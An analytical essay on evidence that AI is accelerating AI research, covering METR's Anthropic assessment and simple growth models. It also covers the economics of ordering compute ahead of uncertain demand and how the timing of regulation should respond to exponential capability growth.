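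Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that data from public models alone would also fit a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with the same growth rate before and after. Mowshowitz thinks the data from unreleased internal models rule this out. The difference affects forecasts because a single jump would make every later milestone arrive earlier by the same amount, whereas a higher growth rate would bring distant milestones forward by more.

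METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and listed what it had to leave out. It says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not settle the question.

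In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic's public statement was on the cautious side, even though the company was about to sell shares to the public and a reputation for accelerating research could have helped the sale. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's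 early warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it. Because the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, nobody can tell from the benchmark data alone whether the pace has doubled.

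In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures at face value and calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, a speedup reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

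### What Google DeepMind reported

A month before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

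On 29 November, The News International published an interview in which Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This may be a change of mind after two more months of work and several new models, but it need not contradict the October report. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI help could be the main thing keeping progress from slowing, which would make it a major factor in the gains even if the growth rate had not changed. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so his remark is weaker evidence about the pace than the October index.

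### How AI could speed up its own development

AI has to make researchers far more than twice as productive before overall progress doubles. Cotra explains why with a simple model. Capability grows because developers use more training compute and because they find better algorithms, and researchers contribute mainly to the algorithms. To find these, they need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, multiplying labour by L speeds up algorithmic progress only by the square root of L. So if algorithms account for half of progress,

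overall speed-up = 0.5 + 0.5·√L

Doubling the overall pace then requires L = 9. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9, and rises to about 10 because faster progress has already used up the easiest ideas. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure of about 12.

Such self-reports have a poor record. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic researchers said that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity, and then that Mythos quadrupled it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubts that the gains were this large, because METR once found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Greenblatt estimated the true gain at 1.6 times rather than 4, which in the formula speeds up overall progress by only 13%. If METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed is right, either researchers' gains have grown enormously since then or Greenblatt's discount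 was too large. But the value of 10 for L also depends on METR's estimate. If the true speed-up is 1.4 times, as in the comparison that includes all developers, L needs to be only about 3.

That is the effect at one moment. Whether it builds on itself depends on a loop that Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour produces more research, and the research produces better AI. Two things happen each time capability doubles. AI becomes more useful for research, which speeds up the next doubling, and the easiest remaining ideas are gone, which slows it down. If research becomes h times as fast with each doubling but the next doubling needs d times as much work, then

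next doubling time = (d/h) · last doubling time

When h is larger than d, doubling times keep getting shorter and growth is superexponential. When the two are equal, growth is exponential, and when h is smaller, growth slows.

Slower steps in research can reduce h over time. Suppose AI can speed up only a share p of the work, because the rest consists of waiting for experiments or of human judgement. If AI does its share s times as fast, research as a whole becomes

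1/((1 - p) + p/s)

times as fast. If p is one half, even infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of research. The table starts with a doubling time of four months and assumes that s doubles each time capability does, while each doubling takes 25% more work than the last. Staff and computing power stay fixed, and all the numbers are invented.

| Doubling | AI speeds up all the work | 80% of the work | Half the work |
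|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Second | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Third | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Fourth | 1.0 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Sixth | 0.4 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Eighth | 0.1 | 3.9 | 9.6 |

In the first column, infinitely many doublings would fit into eleven months, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth. In the second, progress becomes about 1.7 times as fast, then slows until the speed-up has almost disappeared. Both columns pass through a 1.7-fold speed-up, so an observer who measures one can't tell whether it will keep growing or has peaked. Davidson similarly concludes from METR's assessment that a twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments prevents AI labour from helping much. It doesn't rule out that this shortage will matter later, which Davidson always thought more plausible.

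METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Some public evidence comes from Anthropic's report that its code output had risen about eightfold. Kwa, lead author of METR's 2025 paper, argues that if the rest of the work were a strict bottleneck, it would limit how much code output could rise. If coding used to take half of everyone's time, for example, output could at most double, since more code would be useless until the other work caught up. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the bottleneck is not strict, unless much of the code is going to waste. It could also mean that staff are testing many more ideas and a smaller share of them turn out to be good.

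In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described a different limit. He thinks AI has to learn many tasks from real failures inside real organisations, which takes time, and that few people will volunteer for the experiment where mistakes are serious. Cotra's main doubt was that training on code and simulations might carry over to such tasks and avoid the wait. She asked whether he would reconsider if outsiders could look inside AI companies and saw AI systems trusted to lead teams and handle large sums of money, and he said this would change his views substantially. METR's visit to Anthropic is the closest outsiders have come to such a look, but its published results are mostly about well-specified tasks, where he would expect fast progress anyway.

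### Why it gets harder to measure

The faster AI improves, the sooner its tests become too easy to measure its progress. Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive and slow. At $150 an hour, which METR once paid developers in a productivity study, a single attempt at a task that takes a working month would cost about $25,000, and a reliable estimate needs several successful attempts. If the horizon is now about a working week and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month in a little over seven months. At that rate, it would double before anyone finished a four-month task.

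Without such tasks, the estimates become very imprecise. Cotra's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of growth at the current rate. A change in the doubling time could easily go unnoticed for a year. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it relied mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic told it. METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step up on checkable tasks, but probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

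Measuring how much AI helps people has become harder too. METR had been running a trial in which developers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. In February, METR (2026) said the results had become unreliable because more and more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate how much AI helps. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

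Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own impressions. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR itself gave reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Its latest approach is to give everyone AI but vary the model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6, from February, achieved in eight. That is a 1.8-fold speed-up from four months of progress. But the pilot was small and tested only one task, with results that are about as easy to check as any in research.

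Research also requires judgement, such as choosing which question to pursue, and METR's November update included some tests of this. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the tests and was not surprised by the results. He has long argued that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, rewards a model for correct answers, which is hard to do when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

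These results are evidence against the idea that AI is close to running a research programme alone. We can learn little from them about how fast its judgement is improving, because a test that every model fails can't measure progress from one model to the next. AI that produces no useful evaluations today might produce one with the next release, or not for many years.

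## What does a one-year error cost a company that buys computing power ahead?

AI developers have to order computing power long before they use it. Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that reserving and building data centres takes a year or two, so Anthropic had to decide early in 2026 how much computing power it would want in 2027. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was then about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year.

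| Growth in revenue | Start of 2026 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $10 billion | $50 billion | $250 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |

Suppose Anthropic had trusted the first row and ordered $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027. Amodei put the full bill at $5 trillion, because the contract would run for five years. If revenue grew only fivefold a year, the company would owe $1 trillion a year and take in $250 billion.

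If revenue kept growing at that rate, it would catch up in ten months, but by then the company would be nearly $400 billion short, not counting staff costs. If growth is tenfold but arrives a year late, the gap would be about $610 billion. By comparison, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026. So a company could go bankrupt even if it forecast its revenue correctly to within a year, which would be excellent accuracy for a forecast of AI capability.

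Amodei went further and said that even $800 billion of revenue would be fatal. That is true if revenue stops growing there, because the company would lose $200 billion every year. But if revenue were still growing tenfold a year, it would pass $1 trillion five weeks later, and the company would need to borrow only about $10 billion. A lender looking at the shortfall can't tell whether revenue is briefly delayed or its growth is levelling off.

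### How much should it buy?

This is a version of an old problem in economics, in which a newspaper seller has to order tomorrow's papers without knowing how many people will want one. Let a be the profit lost on each unit the buyer is short, and b the money lost on each unit too many. One more unit gains a if demand turns out to be higher than the order Q, and loses b if it doesn't. Buying more is worthwhile until the two balance, which happens when

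chance that demand is at most Q = a/(a + b)

If a shortage costs as much as a surplus, the buyer should order enough for the median forecast. If a shortage costs twice as much, the buyer should order enough to meet demand in two cases out of three.

Amodei gave Patel some simplified numbers that fit this rule. A developer spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of it serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half trains new models. Each dollar of compute that demand justifies therefore earns $1.50, so a is 50 cents. The developer can use a surplus dollar of compute for research, so b is a dollar minus whatever that research is worth.

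In an invented forecast, the company's median revenue at the end of 2027 is $250 billion, with a one-in-six chance of $1 trillion or more and a one-in-six chance of about $60 billion or less (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). We assume the company can lose $100 billion in the following year before it runs out of money and, for simplicity, that revenue stays level during that year.

| Value of a spare dollar of compute to research | Share of cases to cover | Compute to buy per year | Chance of bankruptcy |
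|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | $92 billion | None |
| 50 cents | 1/2 | $167 billion | 17% |
| 75 cents | 2/3 | $303 billion | 44% |

The figures in the third column depend heavily on the value of research, which nobody knows precisely. The last column is a bigger problem, because the rule maximises average profit and so counts a loss of $200 billion as exactly twice as bad as a loss of $100 billion. That works for a newspaper seller, who sells every day and whose good and bad days average out. But an AI developer that goes bankrupt also loses all its later profits, and even valuable research doesn't provide the cash to pay suppliers in the meantime.

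In this example, a company that accepts at most a 5% chance of bankruptcy can buy only about $125 billion of compute a year, however much it values research. Every extra dollar in reserve raises that limit by a dollar. In the June interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei gave this as the reason a company with healthy finances keeps raising money, calling it "the buffer against this cone of uncertainty."

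Amodei concluded in February that Anthropic should buy enough computing power to support hundreds of billions in revenue, but not trillions. He said the company had bought enough for "pretty strong upside worlds", but not for another full run of tenfold growth. He also said things would have to go pretty badly before it was in financial trouble.

### Patel's objection

Patel thought this caution was hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecasts. Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a huge number of AI workers as able as Nobel Prize winners, within one to three years. People earn roughly $50 trillion a year in wages, so such workers should be worth trillions. Patel argued that someone who believed this forecast should want the largest data centre available, and that Anthropic seemed to be buying more like a company that expected these workers in ten years.

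Amodei answered that capability and revenue follow separate curves. He was fairly confident about when the technology would arrive, but much less sure how long customers would take to pay trillions for it. He thought it might take one or two years, or even five, though he doubted it would be that long. He also pointed out that nobody could deliver $10 trillion of compute in mid-2027 anyway, and that the industry was already building at about the pace Patel had in mind. By his estimate, the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centres in 2026 and tripling that each year, which leads to around 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, that is $3 to $4.5 trillion a year.

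A developer may know exactly when the technology will arrive and still not know when customers will adopt it. When revenue is growing tenfold a year, two years of uncertainty about adoption makes revenue uncertain by a factor of 100. A modest order for computing power is therefore weak evidence that a developer privately expects slow progress.

It is less convincing against Patel's follow-up that a company with a country of geniuses doesn't need customers to adopt them, because it could have them start businesses or do AI research. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns, and asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would achieve much more than $300 billion. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If so, extra research compute may be worth more than Amodei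 allowed, though it still wouldn't bring in money in time to pay the bills.

### When rivals buy more

Patel replied to the question about $300 billion that the extra compute matters a great deal if a competitor is buying a trillion dollars' worth. Amodei conceded there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

In the purchase rule, a bigger rival raises *a*, the cost of having too little compute. Customers who can't get enough from one developer go to the other, and a developer that diverts compute from research to keep those customers may have a worse model next year. Each company therefore has a reason to order more than it would without rivals. But the companies compete partly for the same customers, so if they all order enough to win them, some of that compute will have no buyers.

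Amodei said in February that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some other developers, and that some of them seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". He did not name them. OpenAI had just given investors a compute target of about $600 billion, and had raised it to $856 billion by July, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

By November the two companies' orders were close in size. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts signed contracts of $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, including optional amounts. The right to cancel lowers b, since a buyer who can cancel loses less by ordering too much. Anthropic can't normally cancel $441.7 billion of its contracts, and can cancel only part of another $218 billion. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation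 terms, so outsiders can't tell how much it could cancel.

### Anthropic guessed low

The next table compares Anthropic's annualised revenue during 2026 with the two growth paths from $10 billion. The February figure comes from Augment Pulse, the May figure from Fortune (2026), and the other two from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). The path values for February and May are for mid-month.

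| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | Tenfold path | Fivefold path |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $14 billion | $13 billion | $12 billion |
| May | $47 billion | $24 billion | $18 billion |
| 30 September | $71 billion | $56 billion | $33 billion |
| 31 October | $81 billion | $68 billion | $38 billion |

In May, revenue was nearly twice what even tenfold annual growth implied. Anthropic didn't have enough compute to meet this demand, and in June the Bloomberg interviewer told Amodei that users were complaining about unreliable service and running out of their allowances. He denied having bought too little "by any reasonable standard". He said Anthropic had planned for compute to grow tenfold a year, and that planning for the first quarter's 80-fold pace would have been irrational, because the company would have had eight times too much compute if growth had then been tenfold. This seems to conflict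 with his February remark that the company had not bought enough for full tenfold growth, unless he meant different periods.

He also said that a developer with enough demand can always find more compute within a month or two. Anthropic did find more, but the $5.0 billion of compute it used under short-term contracts in the third quarter cost significantly more than compute under its long-term ones, according to the prospectus as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a $974 million profit in the previous one. It blamed the loss mainly on this compute and on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

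Amodei had told Patel that profit comes from underestimating demand and losses come from overestimating it. Anthropic underestimated demand and still made a loss, because it made emergency purchases of compute, which his simplified model leaves out. That loss was tiny compared with what overestimating demand could have cost. If the short-term compute cost twice the normal price, the extra came to $2.5 billion, or about 15% of the quarter's revenue. Missed sales, which don't appear in the accounts, may have cost Anthropic more, but a company can survive those more easily than a $400 billion shortfall.

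The tenfold path also looks less safe than the table suggests. Anthropic was three to four months ahead of it in May but less than one month ahead by the end of October. Quarterly revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, and annualised revenue rose 14% in October. Both rates are slightly below fivefold a year. If fivefold growth continued, annualised revenue would be about $106 billion at the end of 2026, almost exactly on the tenfold path, but only about $530 billion at the end of 2027. A company that had ordered $1 trillion of compute based on a correct forecast for 2026 would be in serious trouble a year later. The prospectus also warns that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

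Anthropic has made a much larger bet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That averages over $100 billion a year, more than its current annualised revenue. Its customers have committed to far less, and Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) points out that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic owes much of the money even if nobody uses the compute.

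Its reserves make this less reckless than it sounds. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion in October, and the share sale in November raised another $81 billion. Together, the two sums would cover about two years of the average compute bill even with no revenue, though the bill will probably start below average and rise above it later.

### OpenAI guessed high

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays these figures from The Wall Street Journal, whose anonymous sources partly blamed GPT-6.2's poor reception. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly and that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

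OpenAI seems to have assumed that its revenue would keep growing at almost the same rate. Revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). That rate is equivalent to fivefold growth in a year, and two more months of it would have taken revenue from $50 billion to about $65 billion. The actual result was 20% below expectations, which implies that the company expected about $62 billion.

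OpenAI isn't close to bankruptcy. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last almost three years at the $45 billion it expects to burn through in 2026. But that $45 billion is more than it had planned, and its compute bills are due to rise. It has also had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, so its reserve is getting harder to refill as its need for one grows.

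Two flat months aren't enough to show that demand for AI has levelled off, especially as Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in one of them. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to the strength of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra, and customers who switched can switch again. Total spending on AI may be easier to forecast than any one developer's share of it, but each developer has to pay for its compute from its own revenue.

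## When should one act if the position on the curve is unknown?

Anthropic ordered too little computing power and made up for it by buying more at short notice, at a higher price. A government that starts writing a law too late can't make up the lost time by paying more, so it has to begin while AI is still well below the level that worries it. How far below depends on the doubling time.

### The timing rule

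Suppose a measure has a lead time of D months and has to be in force when some capability reaches a threshold. If the capability doubles every T months, then D months before the threshold it still has D/T doublings to go. So the measure must start when

share of the threshold reached = 2^(-D/T)

| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 55% | 35% | 12.5% |
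| 12 months | 30% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 24 months | 9% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 36 months | 3% | 0.2% | 0.0004% |

Legislators who need 24 months to put a law in place must start when AI's time horizon is about one eleventh of the threshold if the horizon doubles every 7 months, and one sixty-fourth if it doubles every 4 months. If the threshold is one working month, or 167 hours, they must start at about 15 hours with the 7-month doubling time and at about two and a half hours with the 4-month one. Faster growth therefore forces people to act on less evidence.

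AI progress can also speed up after legislators have started work on a law. If they start when AI is at one eleventh of the threshold and expect it to double every seven months, they expect it to reach the threshold in about 24 months, just as the law takes effect. But if the doubling time drops to four months right after they start, AI reaches the threshold after 14 months and is at about six times the threshold when the law takes effect ten months later.

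Nobody knows the date of a threshold exactly, and anyone who aims for their median forecast will be late about half the time. The newspaper seller's rule from the previous section works for dates too. Let e be the cost of each month that a measure is in force before it is needed, and l the cost of each month that it is missing afterwards. The expected cost is lowest if the measure is ready on the date when

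chance that AI has already passed the threshold = e/(e + l)

Suppose the median forecast puts the threshold three years away, with a one-in-six chance that it comes more than a year earlier than that and the same chance that it comes more than a year later. Someone who thinks being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early will want the measure ready in about 20 months, when there is a 10% chance that the threshold has already been reached. If the measure takes 24 months to prepare, they should have started four months ago. Someone with the same forecast who thinks being a month early is three times as bad as being a month late can wait another 20 months before starting, so the two start dates are two years apart.

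Some of the loudest disagreements about regulation are of this kind. Katja Grace, who ran the surveys of AI researchers, writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the stakes of overregulation are minuscule compared with those of underregulation. She thinks a society that stopped AI by mistake would soon start again. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the wrong rules, set too early, could freeze society into a brittle order. Ball is cautious about rules even though he thinks that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years and that AI-assisted bioweapons are a real threat.

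### "Too early or too late"

People who worry about AI often say that one can respond to an exponential only too early or too late. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, has repeated it many times, but it is unclear who said it first. The idea is older in public health. Michael Leavitt, then the US health secretary, warned in 2007 that everything done before a pandemic will seem alarmist and everything done afterwards inadequate. "If you wait for big numbers, it will be too late," the emergency physician Paul Biddinger said in June 2020, as quoted in Hot Air's *How the world can avoid screwing up the response to COVID-19 again* (2020).

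The timing rule gives a right moment to act, and a late response is usually better than none, so the saying is not literally true. But the window is short. If acting one doubling too early or too late is tolerable, it lasts two doubling times, which was about a week for COVID-19 in March 2020 and is eight months for a capability that doubles every four months. A response at the right moment will also look premature, because the level of infection or capability is still low.

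The saying's weakness as advice is that it would justify acting on every small number. Two cases that become six and then 18 may grow into thousands or peter out, according to the article that quotes Biddinger.

### What a week's delay cost in 2020

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University estimated in a 2020 preprint how many COVID-19 infections and deaths earlier restrictions would have prevented in the United States. They fitted a transmission model to reported infections and deaths in 3,142 counties, then reran it with the changes in transmission from 15 March onwards shifted to earlier dates. A shift of one week would have reduced reported infections by 56.5% and deaths by 54%, or about 35,000, by 3 May. A shift of two weeks would have prevented about 89% of both. In the New York area, where the virus was spreading faster, one week would have prevented 83%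 of infections.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* reports similar simulations for England, in which locking down one week earlier reduces cases by 74% and two weeks earlier by 93%. A doubling time of 3.6 days is enough to produce both figures, and it is close to the 3.8 days that *Social distancing to slow the US COVID-19 epidemic* gives for American cases before distancing took effect.

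Any simulation in which infections multiply will show that delay leads to many more of them, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of the Columbia preprint by Johns Hopkins's Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium, objects that the model lumps all restrictions together and that its results apply mainly to dense cities. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that timing had only a modest effect on how soon cases and deaths peaked, except in regions that acted late. This doesn't refute the simulations, since an epidemic can peak on the same day with many more or many fewer cases.

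Meanwhile, American health officials kept telling the public that the risk was low. CIDRAP's *Public health's share of the blame* observes that this was technically true, because there were still few cases. But the same officials would never say in October, before the flu season, that the risk of flu is low.

*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* applies this lesson to AI, using an analogy from the philosopher Will MacAskill, but concedes that continued exponential growth is less certain for AI than it was for the virus. Another difference is that a lockdown directly reduces infections, whereas a law requiring companies to publish their safety tests may leave AI's doubling time unchanged. Keeping people apart also works against almost any respiratory virus, even a poorly understood one, while the only remedy for AI that is nearly as general is to stop building it.

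The time available to learn before acting is best measured by how many doublings fit into the lead time. According to *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, waiting for more information can sometimes be worthwhile, but a fast epidemic leaves "effectively no time to learn". In the Columbia model, infections took about nine days to show up in the figures, and imposing a lockdown took a few more, for a total delay of three or four doublings. AI doubles in months rather than days, but laws also take longer than lockdowns. If an AI law takes 24 months, that is between three and four doublings at a doubling time of seven months, or six at a doubling time of four months. By this measure, a legislature facing AI is no better off than a health ministry was in March 2020, and may be worse off.

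### Rules aimed at the wrong thing

The formula with e and l assumes that an early measure is complete and simply goes unused until it is needed. The better objection to acting early is that people will design the measure badly because they don't yet know what the danger will be. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) recalls that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers.

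Leicht's *A Moving Target* treats the European Union's AI Act as a modern warning. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems mainly by their use, such as hiring or policing. ChatGPT came out the next year and had no particular use, so legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models. Amodei, who has seen the same thing happen inside his own company, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that with a fixed list of safety requirements, things that hardly matter are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. Such a list is much harder to change in a law than in a company's own policy.

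Acting early can also damage a developer's credibility. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released increasingly large versions over the following months and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates had published their own copy. Many researchers had dismissed the episode as a publicity stunt, and critics still bring it up when a developer calls a new model dangerous.

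The timing rule gives hardly any support for OpenAI's delay, although the delay did little harm and OpenAI had described its decision as an experiment. The rule favours an early start only for things that take a long time, such as training inspectors or passing laws. Withholding a model works immediately, so a developer can wait until it has a dangerous one. The early trial gave OpenAI some practice but made later warnings less believable.

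An article on the legal website Lawfare argues that policymakers are far more likely to act rashly than to wait too long, and that their mistakes become obstacles that outlast the technology. It recommends temporary rules, which would limit the damage. However, people can say "too early" at almost any date. The writer Nick Heer, quoted in Birchtree's *It's always too soon…or too late*, calls this a rhetorical trick, because the companies keep growing in the meantime, which makes them harder to regulate.

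### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, shortly after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading developer paused.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing AI development made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

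A pause in 2023 was probably too early for useful experiments on controlling advanced AI. GPT-4 had a time horizon of three or four minutes, and it is hard to see how six more months with it would have taught anyone to control an AI that works alone for a week. But the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" also called for developers to agree on safety protocols, and for governments to create regulators, audits and liability rules. That work takes years and needs little access to powerful models. A six-month pause at any point before a capability threshold gives a legislature six more months, so for this purpose a pause in 2023 could have been as useful as one in 2026.

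Governments might have wasted the six months arguing about whether there was a problem. Amodei recalls that most policymakers then saw AI as a much more mundane technology, like the latest consumer app.

Supporters of a pause now disagree with Amodei mainly about how long the work will take. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he again called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI has great benefits and that it can be built safely. Lifland (2026) replied the next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that developers should pause AI research as soon as possible. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, not one or two. If he is right, the work should have started when there was almost nothing to see, and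 even the 2023 letter came late.

### Dates, triggers and options

The *International AI Safety Report*, which about a hundred experts led by Bengio published in January 2025, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on weak evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. The report describes two ways to ease the dilemma: triggers that set off specific measures when new evidence appears, and a requirement that developers show a model is safe before they release it.

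How well a plan handles the dilemma depends on how the curve continues. The table compares four plans for the same law, which takes 18 months to pass and another six to take effect. In each case, the time horizon starts at one hour and the threshold is 167 hours.

| Plan | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Horizon levels off at 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect on a fixed date, month 52 | On time | 22 months late | In force for nothing |
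| Start legislating when the horizon reaches 15 hours | On time | 10 months late | Never written |
| Start legislating now | 28 months early | 6 months early | In force for nothing |
| Pass the law now, switch it on at 15 hours | 18 months early | 6 months early | Passed, never switched on |

A fixed date is easy to enforce because nobody can dispute that it has arrived. But whoever sets it has to guess the doubling time, and the date stays the same even if the guess is wrong. A promise not to act until a fixed date has the same problem. In 2025 the US Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years, long enough for the time horizon to grow more than 100,000-fold at a seven-month doubling time. Leicht thinks it is good that the ban failed, since AI might require urgent action at any point. Fixed dates are more useful for ending rules, as *Lawfare* recommends, than for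 starting them, because anyone who wants to keep an expiring rule has to defend it again with newer evidence.

The last plan in the table does best overall. It completes the slow part, passing the law, before anyone knows whether the law is needed, so only six months remain after the trigger. But legislators have to write the law when they know least about the danger. They can leave the details to an agency, but then they have to trust the agency.

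### When the measurement lags

Triggers depend on accurate, current measurements. Suppose published estimates run three months behind the newest models and put the time horizon too low by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler found that METR's human timings could shift the estimate by that much. With a four-month doubling time, the law in the last row would then take effect in the same month that AI reaches the threshold. If legislators wait for a measured time horizon of 15 hours before they start writing the law, they are 18 months late.

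To allow for a lag of M months and an underestimate by a factor of F, the trigger has to be set at

share of the threshold = 2^(-(D + M)/T) / F

For a measure that takes six months to put in place, with the lag and error above, this puts the trigger at about 9% of the threshold, compared with 35% if measurement were instant and exact. Poor measurement therefore means setting triggers lower, where false alarms are more likely.

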